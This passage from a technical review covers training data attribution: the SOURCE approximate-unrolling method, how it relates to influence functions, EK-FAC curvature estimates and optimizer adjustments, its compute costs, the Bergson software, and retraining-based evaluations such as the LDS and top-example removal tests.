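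### Influence functions as the limit of unrolling

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this limit without using segments. They track the parameters $\theta$ together with the response $r$, which is the derivative of the parameters as the example loses weight. For very small learning rates, the two follow a pair of differential equations:

$$\dot\theta=-\nabla\mathcal J(\theta),\qquad \dot r=-\nabla^2\mathcal J(\theta)\,r+\nabla\mathcal L(z_m,\theta).$$

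Here $\mathcal J$ is the average training loss, and time is the running total of the learning rates. The first equation is gradient descent in continuous time. In the second, the example's gradient pushes the response away from zero and positive curvature pulls it back. If the curvature $\sigma$ and the gradient $g$ stay constant along a direction, the solution is

$$r(t)=e^{-\sigma t}\,r(0)+\frac{1-e^{-\sigma t}}{\sigma}\,g.$$

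The two coefficients are $F_S$ and $F_r$ with $t=\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell$. SOURCE therefore solves the same equation with curvature and gradient assumed constant within each segment. As $t$ grows, the response approaches $g/\sigma$, the influence function.

The theorem covers the harder case in which both keep changing. The proof tracks the gap between the response and the influence function at the final minimum. Curvature shrinks this gap at a rate set by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, while the movement of the parameters widens it. As the parameters settle, they widen the gap less and less, and it shrinks to zero. Standard results on stochastic approximation then show that SGD with shrinking learning rates eventually follows the differential equations, so the response under SGD has the same limit.

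The theorem needs several conditions:

- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and vary smoothly with the parameters.
- The learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one. Rates proportional to $1/t$ qualify, and a constant rate does not.
- The parameters and the response stay bounded.
- Training ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the response diverges.
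- At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component along exactly flat directions. Otherwise each step would add to the response and nothing would shrink it.
- The nonzero eigenvalues at the minima do not come arbitrarily close to zero.
- Near the minima, continuous-time gradient descent converges fast enough for its distance from the end point, added up over time, to stay finite.

None of these requires a convex loss or a unique minimum, so the theorem justifies influence functions for a much wider class of models than the classical derivation does. It still doesn't cover some common training setups, such as the constant learning rate Bae and colleagues used for their regression networks.

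Even when every condition holds, the limit is the influence function plus an unspecified component along the flat directions. This component depends on the history of the run. For generalised linear models such as logistic regression, it is zero. For a network trained on Concrete, a small regression dataset, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the query gradient lay almost entirely outside the flat directions, so the component hardly affected the predictions.

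On the same dataset, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolling and by influence functions rose to about 90% late in training, and was higher for smaller learning rates. This supports the theorem, but the experiment compared the two sets of predictions only with each other, not with the results of retraining. The paper proposes influence functions as a less compute-intensive substitute for unrolling in language modelling. But the theorem gives no practical estimate of how long training must last, so it cannot establish whether a particular pretraining run was long enough.

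### Attribution as predicting a distribution

Removing an example changes the distribution of models that training can produce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional training data attribution as the task of predicting this change. Their procedure trains a model on the full dataset, adds $r/N$ to its parameters, and treats the result as an approximate draw from the distribution without the example. Repeating this with new seeds gives more draws. After long enough training, the influence function can replace the unrolled response.

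Predicting the average result of many retraining runs is more realistic than predicting one particular run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that even with a fixed seed, removing an example can change when the others appear, and chaotic training dynamics can then take the parameters far from those of the original run. A derivative taken around the original parameters cannot predict where that run will end, but it may still predict the average.

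They also tested the idea on a practical task by removing the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images predicted to reduce validation loss the most when left out. Choosing the images by scores averaged over ten models improved accuracy more than choosing them separately for each model. But averaging also reduces noise in the scores, so the test does not isolate the benefit of the distributional view.

Removing data can also change how much predictions vary between runs without changing their average. The usual LDS compares means, and SOURCE also targets an average effect. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of the Concrete dataset, only 8% of the subsets in the top tenth by change in mean were also in the top tenth by change in variance. In their experiments, only unrolled differentiation, and not influence functions, predicted changes in variance well. The agreement between the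 two methods in the limit therefore does not guarantee that they are interchangeable for every measurement after a realistic amount of training.

A second theorem in the same paper assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a set of parameters falls exponentially as its loss rises. In the low-temperature limit, all the probability lies on the global minima, and for a small enough change in an example's weight, the influence function gives the small shift that brings the old distribution closest to the new one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The training history has no effect under this assumption, so segments could add nothing. The assumption fits poorly when a run stopped early or switched datasets.

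### When curvature changes during training

A direction that starts steep and becomes flat shows what segments can add. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, there are two segments of 100 steps, and a training example's gradient along this direction is always 1. The curvature is 1 in the first segment and 0.01 in the second. If we omit the factor $1/N$, the first segment produces a displacement of 1.00, of which 0.90 remains after the second. The second segment adds 9.52, for a total of 10.42. Applying the exact factor at every step gives 10.43.

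If the order is reversed, the first segment builds up 9.52, but the steep second segment erases almost all of it and adds 1.00 of its own. The total is about 1.00. Other ways of combining the same information give very different answers:

| Calculation | Curvature 1, then 0.01 | Curvature 0.01, then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact unrolling | 10.43 | 1.00 |
| Two chained segments | 10.42 | 1.00 |
| One segment with averaged curvature | 1.98 | 1.98 |
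| Average of the two checkpoints' inverses | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Final checkpoint, undamped inverse | 100 | 1.00 |
| Final checkpoint, damped with $\lambda=0.05$ | 16.67 | 0.95 |

Both kinds of averaging give the same value in either order, although the true effects differ by a factor of ten. Using more checkpoints does not fix this, because averaging discards their order. Chaining preserves the order by shrinking each segment's contribution according to the curvature that comes after it.

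The final checkpoint alone gives the right answer when training ends in a steep stretch, so the extra computation for segments is wasted. If training ends in a flat stretch, the undamped inverse is about ten times too large, because 100 steps are too few to converge there. Damping can correct much of that error. The value 0.05 in the table is $1/(\bar\eta K)$ for the whole run, and $\lambda=0.086$ would reproduce the exact answer in the first column. A well-tuned influence function could therefore match the chain in a single direction.

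Damping fails when two directions end with the same curvature but have different histories. If the curvature had been 0.01 throughout, the exact effect would have been about 18.1 instead of 10.43. The final curvature is 0.01 in both cases, so a damped influence function gives them the same weight for any $\lambda$. Segments should outperform even a carefully damped influence function if such differences are common and the query gradient is sensitive to them.

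Changes in the example's gradient matter too. Suppose the gradient is 1 in the first segment and 0.1 in the second, as might happen when a model learns to fit the example. If the curvature is 1 throughout, the second segment erases the first segment's contribution and the effect is 0.1. An influence function at the final checkpoint gives this value, while a single segment with the average gradient gives 0.55. If the curvature is 0.001 throughout, both contributions remain almost intact and the effect is 10.85. The single segment is almost exact at 10.89, while the influence function gives 1.96, even with $\lambda=0.05$. A single averaged segment should help in flat directions but may do worse than an influence function in steep ones, while several segments can handle both.

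### Two training stages

Sequential training changes the data as well as the curvature. For an example that appears only in the first of two stages, Bae and colleagues keep only the term $\bar S_2\bar r_1/N_1$, where $N_1$ is the size of the first dataset. Suppose each stage has 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Along a direction with curvature 0.01 in both stages, 8.61 of the 9.52 built up in the first stage remains at the end, as in the uniform run cut in two. Along a direction with curvature 1 in both stages, the first stage builds up 1.00 and only about 0.00005 remains.

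An influence function cannot reproduce this pattern with any constant amount of damping. The surviving effect is more than 100,000 times as large in the flat direction as in the steep one, but with weights of the form $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ the ratio is at most 100, and only when there is no damping. An influence function will therefore give far too much weight to steep directions when it scores first-stage examples, so the case for segments is stronger here than for a model that only stopped early.

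The second dataset may also give the loss curvature along different directions from the first. If a direction has curvature 0.01 in the first stage and 1 in the second, the first stage builds up 9.52 along it, and only about 0.0004 of that remains after the second. How much of an early example's influence remains depends mainly on whether the second dataset constrains the same directions.

The formula also predicts that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer steps should preserve more of the original training data's influence, even if the final curvature is the same. For example, when the second-stage curvature is 0.1, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 preserve 37% of an earlier effect, while 100 steps at a rate of 0.05 preserve 61%.

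### Where the approximation should fail

The most obvious danger is rapid change within a segment. Suppose the curvature in the earlier example falls from 1 to 0.01 at step 150, while the segment boundary stays at step 100. Exact unrolling gives 5.83. The two-segment approximation gives only 1.97, because the steep first half of the last segment dominates its average curvature, making the average far too high for the flat second half. Shorter segments help only if there are enough checkpoints to detect the change.

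Bae and colleagues mention foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted, as a natural use for segments. They fine-tuned the language models in their experiments instead of pretraining them, so their results don't show how many segments a full pretraining run would need.

Correlation between steps within a segment causes the same kind of error as correlation between segments. Suppose the curvature stays at 0.001 in half of all runs and at 0.1 in the other half. Over 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, 68% of a displacement survives on average, but SOURCE uses the mean curvature, which gives 60%.

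Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian probably causes the most error early in training. The Gauss-Newton Hessian omits a term that depends on how the network's outputs curve as the parameters change, weighted by the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, this term is small once the model fits its data closely. The approximation is therefore least reliable for underconverged models, which are among the cases where segments should help most.

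The omitted term can also make the true curvature negative, and SOURCE then misses the growth of a displacement. This may not make its predictions worse. A real displacement cannot keep growing exponentially, because the parameters soon leave the region where the derivative is accurate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that the usual definition of influence may be limited because the response diverges at saddle points.

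The last source of error is the size of the removal, since SOURCE, exact unrolling and influence functions are all first-order estimates. They can work well for removing a single example. On Concrete, the correlation between the mean effects predicted by unrolling and those measured by retraining approached 90% when the effects were averaged over hundreds of seeds. Removing half the dataset is a much larger change. For a model that only estimates a mean, the first-order prediction for removing a fraction $p$ of the data is $1-p$ times the true effect, so the prediction for removing half the data is half the true effect.

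A rank correlation such as the LDS would not detect this error, because the error scales the predictions for all subsets of the same size by the same factor. In a neural network, large removals can also change the curvature and send training towards different minima. These changes may affect some subsets more than others, and adding more segments cannot account for them, because every segment is based on the run on the full dataset.

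## Checkpoints, curvature estimates and computing cost

The segmented formula requires an average gradient and an average curvature matrix for each segment, and an implementation estimates both from a few checkpoints. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in most of their experiments, divided among three segments covering early, middle and late training.

One example is *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*, a model on the sharing site Hugging Face that was fine-tuned using their recipe for language modelling. The run takes 1,746 steps, or three passes over 4,656 passages of text, and saves a checkpoint every 291 steps. Grouping the six checkpoints in pairs gives three segments of 582 steps, each covering one pass over the data.

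### The procedure

For a model trained with SGD, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Train the model and save $C$ checkpoints, along with the learning rate at each step.
2. Group the checkpoints into $L$ consecutive segments. For each segment, note the number of steps $K_\ell$ and the average learning rate $\bar\eta_\ell$.
3. Estimate the curvature at every checkpoint with EK-FAC and average the estimates within each segment. This gives the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\bar H_\ell$.
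4. Apply the functions $F_S$ and $F_r$ to the eigenvalues of each segment.
5. Compute the query gradient at the final checkpoint and call it $v_L$. Then work backwards from the last segment to the first, computing
$$u_\ell=F_r(\bar H_\ell)\,v_\ell,\qquad v_{\ell-1}=F_S(\bar H_\ell)\,v_\ell.$$
6. Compute each training example's gradient at every checkpoint and average within segments to get $\bar g_\ell$.
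7. Add up the products to get the score, $\tau_{\text{SOURCE}}=\sum_\ell u_\ell\cdot\bar g_\ell$.

An implementation can take the product of $u_\ell$ with the example's gradient at each checkpoint and average the resulting numbers, so it never has to store the average gradients.

The user chooses the segment boundaries. If training had two stages, one boundary belongs between them. Scoring only first-stage examples then requires their gradients only at first-stage checkpoints, but it still requires the curvature of the second stage. For ordinary runs, Bae and colleagues used equal segments. They suggest placing boundaries automatically where the gradients or curvature change, but leave this to future work.

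The averages also depend on where the checkpoints lie. In the GPT-2 example, each pair lies at the middle and the end of its segment, so the averages give more weight to the segment's second half. The first segment has no checkpoint before step 291, so the estimates miss any rapid change at the start of training.

### EK-FAC for one linear layer

A curvature matrix has one row and one column per parameter, so the matrix for a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones.

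Take a layer that multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce outputs $s=Wa$, and let $d$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. The gradient with respect to the weights is then $d\,a^\top$, in which every entry is one entry of $d$ times one entry of $a$. EK-FAC averages over the training data to get two covariance matrices,

$$\Sigma_a=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\qquad \Sigma_d=\mathbb E[dd^\top].$$

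If $a$ and $d$ were independent, the layer's Gauss-Newton Hessian would be the Kronecker product $\Sigma_a\otimes\Sigma_d$, which contains every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of the other. Each of its eigenvectors is the Kronecker product $p_j\otimes q_i$ of an eigenvector $p_j$ of $\Sigma_a$ and an eigenvector $q_i$ of $\Sigma_d$, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues.

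The gradient $d$ in this calculation uses a label drawn at random from the model's predictions instead of the true label. Wang and colleagues note that using true labels would give a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which does not have the same properties. For example, when a regression model fits its data perfectly, the true-label gradients are all zero even though the loss still has curvature.

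Activations and gradients are not really independent, so EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but measures the eigenvalues again:

$$\Lambda_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[(q_i^\top d)^2\,(p_j^\top a)^2\big].$$

Suppose a layer has a single weight. On half the examples the activation is 1 and the gradient is 2 or −2, and on the other half the activation is 3 and the gradient is 1 or −1. The squared activation averages 5 and the squared gradient averages 2.5, so treating the two as independent gives a curvature of 12.5. The corrected eigenvalue averages the product of the two squares over the examples. That product is $1\times4$ on one half and $9\times1$ on the other, so the average is 6.5. In a segment whose learning rates sum to 0.1, the uncorrected value implies that 29% of a displacement survives, but the correct figure is 52%.

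A feed-forward layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, or 2.4 million weights. At four bytes a number, the layer's full curvature matrix would occupy about 22 terabytes, while the two sets of eigenvectors and the corrected eigenvalues take about 50 megabytes. According to Wang and colleagues, storage for a network with layers of equal width grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the time for the eigendecompositions grows with the 1.5th power of that number.

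SOURCE benefits from having the eigenvectors and eigenvalues explicitly, because it needs two different functions of the same matrix. For a gradient arranged as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as $W$, applying either function means rotating $V$ into the eigenvector basis, multiplying each entry by the function's value at the matching eigenvalue, and rotating back:

$$F(\bar H_\ell)\,V=Q_d\big[F(\Lambda)\odot(Q_d^\top V Q_a)\big]Q_a^\top.$$

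Here the columns of $Q_a$ and $Q_d$ are the eigenvectors, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Computing the exponential therefore takes no more computation than computing an inverse.

Eigenvalues from different checkpoints belong to different directions, so they should not be averaged directly. Bae and colleagues first average the covariance matrices over the checkpoints in a segment and compute one set of eigenvectors from the averages. They then measure the corrected eigenvalues along these shared directions at each checkpoint and average them.

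The second measurement also corrects the error from averaging the covariances separately. Suppose that along one direction the mean squares of the activation and the gradient are 2 and 0.5 at one checkpoint, and 4 and 0.1 at the next. If the two are independent at each checkpoint, the curvatures are 1.0 and 0.4, which average 0.7. Averaging the corrected eigenvalues gives this value, but multiplying the averaged covariances gives $3\times0.3=0.9$. The checkpoints still share one set of eigenvectors, which can't match every checkpoint exactly if the main directions of curvature rotate during the segment.

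### What EK-FAC leaves out

EK-FAC ignores all interactions between layers. For example, a two-layer network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, with both weights and the input equal to 1 and the loss equal to half the squared error. Raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the Gauss-Newton Hessian has no curvature in that direction. It has a curvature of 2 in the direction that raises both weights equally. EK-FAC treats the weights separately and assigns a curvature of 1 to both directions.

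Within a layer, the correction fixes the curvature along the chosen eigenvectors, but the eigenvectors still depend on the independence assumption. Implementations also usually draw only one label per input, which adds some noise.

EK-FAC makes two further assumptions for convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its gradient is a sum over positions. EK-FAC assumes that activations and gradients have the same statistics at every position, and that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. Photographs tend to violate both assumptions, since the subject is often near the centre and neighbouring positions often belong to the same object. Wang and colleagues found that influence functions based on EK-FAC did worse on a convolutional network than on fully connected ones. To correct the estimate, they run an iterative solver,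 starting from the EK-FAC result, for 200 or 300 iterations per segment for each query.

In practice, some parameters receive no curvature estimate. In their influence-function calculations, Bae and colleagues left out normalisation and embedding layers, and the embeddings hold nearly a third of the parameters in the smallest GPT-2. For both influence functions and SOURCE, Wang and colleagues used only GPT-2's feed-forward layers, which hold less than half of its parameters. The scores omit any effect a training example has through the excluded parameters.

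### Adjusting for the optimizer

For SGD with momentum $\beta$, the procedure is the same but uses the learning rate divided by $1-\beta$. Wang and colleagues trained a network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, for 1,920 steps with a learning rate of 0.03 and a momentum of 0.9. The adjusted rate is 0.3, so each of three equal segments has an implied damping of $1/(0.3\times640)=0.0052$, which matches the damping they list for their influence functions on that task. Without the adjustment, the value would be ten times as large. But for their two regression datasets, the same calculation gives about ten times the damping they list, and they do not explain the difference.

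Adam also uses momentum, but it averages past gradients with weights that add up to 1, so the learning rate needs no division. For AdamW, the exponential uses the diagonal approximation to the Hessian, which has one entry $h_i$ for each parameter. Bae and colleagues collect these entries while measuring the corrected eigenvalues. If the preconditioner multiplies that parameter's gradient by $p_i$, the share of a displacement that survives the segment is

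$$e_i=\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\,p_i h_i).$$

Let $E_\ell$ be the diagonal matrix of these shares. Step 5 of the procedure then becomes

$$u_\ell=\bar H_\ell^{-1}(I-E_\ell)\,v_\ell,\qquad v_{\ell-1}=E_\ell\,v_\ell,$$

where only the inverse uses EK-FAC.

Neither adjustment accounts for weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. In SGD, weight decay adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, and the formulas of Bae and colleagues have no separate term for it. Adding the constant to each eigenvalue would correct this. In the FashionMNIST run the constant is 0.001, which alone would shrink a displacement from the first step to 56% of its size by the end of training. In the GPT-2 run, weight decay shrinks a displacement by only about 0.05%, so it can be ignored.

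### Fast-SOURCE

Fast-SOURCE is a variant that needs less compute. It averages the parameters of the checkpoints in each segment, then computes the curvature and training gradients at that average. It still takes the query gradient from the final checkpoint and chains the segments together as before.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, the shortcut of averaging the parameters would introduce no error, because the gradient would change linearly with the parameters and the curvature would be constant. Otherwise, the mean gradient and curvature across checkpoints differ from the gradient and curvature at the averaged parameters. For example, with a loss of $\theta^4/4$ and checkpoints at $\theta=1$ and $\theta=3$, the mean gradient is 14 and the mean curvature is 15, but at the averaged parameter, $\theta=2$, the gradient is 8 and the curvature is 12. The approximation should therefore work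 best when the checkpoints in a segment are close together, and it is identical to SOURCE when each segment has only one checkpoint.

Bae and colleagues found Fast-SOURCE generally less accurate than SOURCE but better than influence functions on the four tasks they tested. Wang and colleagues adopted parameter averaging for the curvature in their variant. In a few settings, they compared this with averaging the curvature over a subset of checkpoints and found no meaningful difference.

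### Cost compared with an influence function

An influence function based on EK-FAC requires three main computations: collecting the curvature statistics, decomposing the covariance matrices, and computing a gradient for every training example. SOURCE repeats most of this work at every checkpoint. Bae and colleagues therefore estimate that it takes about $C$ times as much computation as the influence function, and that Fast-SOURCE takes about $L$ times as much. In their usual settings, $C$ is six and $L$ is three.

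Counting the operations gives a more detailed picture:

| Operation | Influence function | SOURCE, $C=6$, $L=3$ | Fast-SOURCE, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data for covariances | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Eigendecompositions per covariance matrix | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Passes for corrected eigenvalues | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Passes for training gradients | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Total passes over the data | 3 | 18 | 9 |

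SOURCE averages the covariances before decomposing them, so it needs only one decomposition per segment. In networks with very wide layers, decomposition is a large part of the computation, so the true multiple should be somewhat below six.

SOURCE can take more compute than training the model. The GPT-2 fine-tuning run makes three passes over its data, while SOURCE makes 18, each needing at least about as much compute as a training pass. Scoring every example therefore takes at least as much compute as roughly six fine-tuning runs, which is far less than the 4,656 runs that leave-one-out retraining would require. For the FashionMNIST network, which trained for 20 passes, attribution takes about as much compute as one more training run. Ensembling over ten models multiplies the compute for both training and attribution by ten.

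The curvature estimates depend only on the model, so they can be reused for any query, and a single set of passes for training gradients can handle many queries at once. Queries that arrive later require those passes again unless the user has stored the gradients. For the GPT-2 example, storing full gradients at six checkpoints would take about 14 terabytes. Bae and colleagues suggest combining SOURCE with TRAK's random projections, which would make reusing gradients practical. At 4,096 numbers per gradient, they would take less than half a gigabyte, although the projection would replace EK-FAC and introduce its own errors.

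These multiples are the best available guide to running time. Bae and colleagues report no wall-clock times, and Wang and colleagues give only iteration counts. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports running times for several attribution methods on a single GPU, but its timing figure omits SOURCE.

### Storage and access to the training run

The checkpoints take little space. AdamW stores two numbers per parameter in addition to the weights, so a GPT-2 checkpoint takes about 1.5 gigabytes and six checkpoints take about 9 gigabytes. The EK-FAC factors for the feed-forward layers add roughly 1.2 gigabytes per segment.

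A more serious constraint is that SOURCE needs information saved during training: intermediate checkpoints, the learning rates, the number of steps and, for optimizers such as Adam, the preconditioner. Bae and colleagues recommend influence functions or TRAK when details of the training process are unavailable.

The need for intermediate checkpoints rules out attribution to the pretraining data of models released only in final form. Quirke and colleagues give Llama and Qwen as examples, and note that users can still apply unrolling methods to their own fine-tuning runs, which produce the necessary checkpoints. The resulting scores cover only the fine-tuning examples. For the AdamW version, intermediate checkpoints must also include the optimizer state, because the preconditioner cannot be recovered from the weights alone.

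### Software

In 2024, Bae and colleagues promised to release their code in Kronfluence, a library for EK-FAC influence functions. Two years later, Quirke and colleagues described the SOURCE implementation in Bergson, a library from the research group EleutherAI, as the first open-source one. Bergson works with models from the Transformers library and runs SOURCE through a command called `approxunrolling`. Its developers report accuracy comparable to the original results.

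Bergson can also perform attribution on models trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Gradients taken only over the additional weights have orders of magnitude fewer entries, which reduces the main recurring part of SOURCE's computation.

Bergson's documentation page *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)* lists several checkpoints as a requirement and suggests six. For everything else, it refers users to an example configuration and the command's entry in the reference manual. It does not mention the optimizer state, but the Hugging Face page for the GPT-2 run includes the full AdamW state with every checkpoint and states that SOURCE needs it. Many training scripts save only the weights, so anyone planning to use SOURCE should save the optimizer state from the start.

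The documentation also describes SOURCE as roughly equivalent to averaging an influence function over several checkpoints. This is a reasonable guide to how much computing SOURCE needs, but its calculation depends on the order of the checkpoints, which a plain average ignores.

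## Retraining tests on models trained close to convergence

SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function, so its value depends on how much better it predicts the results of retraining. The first evidence comes from experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and its preprint. In nine of the tasks, a model trains on one fixed dataset until it is close to convergence, where segments should in theory give only a small advantage.

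### How the experiments worked

The tasks cover regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. Bae and colleagues used 100 random subsets of the training data for each.

| Task | Model | Retrainings per subset | Training runs per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, Parkinsons (regression) | Three-layer network | 100 | 10,000 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST | Three-layer network | 10 | 1,000 |
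| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9, a small convolutional network | 20 | 2,000 |
| SST-2, QNLI, RTE (text classification) | BERT, a pretrained language model | 5 | 500 |
| WikiText-2 (language modelling) | GPT-2 | 5 | 500 |

The three text classification datasets come from GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding. In RTE, for example, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The measurement was the margin for classification, the absolute error for regression and the loss for language modelling.

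Bae and colleagues kept the tasks small because the tests required so much computing for retraining. They considered only models that train in under 20 minutes on their hardware, and retraining for one task at one subset size still took up to 210 hours. They also limited the data to about a tenth of MNIST and FashionMNIST, and at most 51,200 examples for each text classification task.

Learning rates and weight decay were chosen by searching for the best validation performance. "Close to convergence" therefore means that a model was trained to a normal stopping point, where the gradients from individual training examples need not cancel exactly.

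SOURCE used its usual six checkpoints and three segments, and TracIn used the same checkpoints. TRAK, influence functions and RepSim used only the final checkpoint. RepSim is a simple baseline that compares the last hidden layer's activations for the query with those for each training example. It uses no gradients and does not estimate the effect of removing training data. Influence functions and SOURCE both used EK-FAC, so the type of curvature approximation can't explain a difference between them, although the influence functions had almost no damping.

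For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) kept the same layout of three segments with two checkpoints each.

Bae and colleagues scored every method twice, once with one trained model and once with ten. For most methods, the ten-model version averages the scores from ten models trained on the full dataset with different seeds. TRAK instead trains each model on a different random half of the data, and each model contributes only to the scores of the examples it trained on. Park and colleagues, who designed TRAK to do well on the LDS, explain the random halves as a way to approximate an example's average leave-one-out effect across many possible training sets.

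This procedure may slightly favour TRAK when the LDS is also computed by retraining on halves of the data. Park and colleagues found that scores computed this way still predicted well at other subset sizes, though the correlation was somewhat lower.

### Scores on FashionMNIST

Bae and colleagues give numerical scores only for FashionMNIST and show the other tasks as charts. With subsets containing half the training data, the LDS of the five main methods was:

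| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.03 either side of these values, so chance in the choice of subsets cannot explain SOURCE's lead. However, the intervals reflect only resampling of the subsets. Training the model being explained with a different seed could move the single-model scores outside these intervals.

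Averaging over ten models hardly helps RepSim or TracIn. Their errors must be similar across models, as expected from methods that ignore curvature. TRAK gains the most, partly because it performs so poorly with a single model. On this task it fits 4,096 projected features to about 6,000 images without damping, which probably makes each model's scores very noisy.

Influence functions gain 0.15 from averaging over seeds and SOURCE gains 0.07, so SOURCE's advantage halves from 0.16 with a single model to 0.08. SOURCE may gain less because it already averages gradients and curvature over several checkpoints, which removes some of the noise that an ensemble would otherwise remove. Even so, SOURCE with one model did about as well as influence functions with ten.

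The remaining gap is larger than one would expect if the model had fully converged, probably because it had not converged in its flattest directions. Training took about 1,900 steps at a momentum-adjusted learning rate of 0.3, so the learning rates add up to about 570. An early effect falls to 1% of its original size when this sum times the curvature reaches 4.6, so directions with curvature below about 0.008 still retained more than 1% of a displacement from the first step. An influence function with almost no damping treats all these directions as fully converged.

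### The other tasks and the CIFAR-10 exception

SOURCE had the highest LDS on all nine tasks with a single model, and on all but CIFAR-10 with ten models. Bae and colleagues left TRAK out of the WikiText-2 comparison because it had no public implementation for language modelling at the time. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* has since included TRAK on that dataset. The documentation for Bergson describes SOURCE as somewhat more accurate than influence functions computed at one checkpoint.

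Bae and colleagues do not name the method that overtook SOURCE on CIFAR-10 or explain this exception. The method was probably TRAK or influence functions, since those are the only other methods they describe as improving greatly with ten models.

If TRAK outperformed SOURCE, EK-FAC may be part of the reason, because its assumptions fit convolutional networks poorly and TRAK does not use it. This would not explain why influence functions might outperform SOURCE, since they rely on EK-FAC as much as SOURCE does.

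Segments may also have had little to capture because of the training recipe. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 2,450 steps with a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.5. If the learning rate averaged half its peak, weight decay alone would shrink a parameter change from the first step to about 0.2% of its size by the end of training. Early examples would then affect the final model almost entirely through later passes over the data. Because SOURCE has no separate term for weight decay, it would also overestimate how much of an early effect survives in flat directions.

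### One segment or three

Bae and colleagues also compared one-segment and three-segment versions of SOURCE, using a single model and subsets of several sizes. Both versions beat the other methods in most cases, and three segments typically scored higher than one. They report this comparison only in charts.

With one segment, SOURCE differs from the influence-function baseline mainly in its averaging over the training run and its implied damping. Some of its advantage must therefore come from these two changes, and dividing the run into segments improves the results further.

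The methods ranked in much the same order whether the subsets contained a small or a large share of the data, so Bae and colleagues tested the remaining tasks only with subsets of half the data. Every method's score dropped sharply only when a single example was removed.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

The LDS removes examples at random, but many users care most about the highest-ranked examples. Bae and colleagues therefore ran a second test that removes those examples and checks whether the prediction changes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) calls this kind of measure the brittleness test, because it finds how many influential examples must be removed before a prediction flips.

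The test works as follows:

1. Train the model with five seeds and choose 100 test examples that all five models classify correctly.
2. For each test example, rank the training examples by how strongly they support the correct prediction.
3. Remove the top $k$ examples, retrain with three seeds and check whether the test example is now misclassified on average.
4. If it is still classified correctly, repeat with a larger $k$, up to six sizes in all.
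5. For each $k$, report the fraction of test examples that flipped after at most $k$ removals.

Each method can require as many as 1,800 training runs. As a control, Bae and colleagues removed random examples from the query's own class to measure how many predictions flip simply because the class has fewer examples.

The preprint reports this test on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, RTE and RotatedMNIST, a version of MNIST with images turned at different angles. Removing the examples that SOURCE ranked highest flipped more predictions than removing those chosen by any other method. The conference version replaces the RTE test with one that uses FashionMNIST with noisy labels and a short training run, and the result is the same.

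RotatedMNIST is a harder case because the model trains in two stages, first on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The test examples are all rotated by 30 degrees, but the retraining test removes only first-stage images. To flip a prediction, a method must find first-stage images whose effect survives the second stage. SOURCE again did best, and Bae and colleagues report that its lead was larger in such cases than on models trained to convergence on one dataset.

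SOURCE also won this test on CIFAR-10, where it had lost its lead on the LDS with ten models. The two results are compatible because the LDS adds up the scores of every example in a subset, so small errors in tens of thousands of scores can accumulate. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 training images each change the margin by 10 units and the rest have no effect. A method that gives every image its true effect plus a random error of about 0.5 will rank those 50 images at the top without a mistake. But its correlation with the results of retraining on random halves will be only

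$$\sqrt{\frac{50\times10^2}{50\times10^2+50{,}000\times0.5^2}}\approx0.53.$$

Someone looking for the images behind one prediction would be well served by this method, despite its modest LDS.

In the removal test, a flip rate near one half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 test examples. Comparisons between methods are more precise because every method uses the same examples. With three seeds, an example can also be misclassified by chance. Because the test stops at the first flip, a chance flip at a small $k$ also counts at every larger $k$.

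### How noise limits the scores

Random variation between training runs lowers the LDS of even a perfect method. Let $V$ be the variance of the true average measurement from one subset to another, and let $W$ be the variance between runs on the same subset. Averaging $R$ runs leaves a noise variance of $W/R$. A method that predicts the true averages perfectly would then have a correlation with the measured ones of

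$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+W/R}}.$$

This formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. If the variance between runs is ten times the variance between subsets, the highest achievable correlation is 0.58 with 5 retrainings per subset, 0.71 with 10, 0.82 with 20 and 0.95 with 100.

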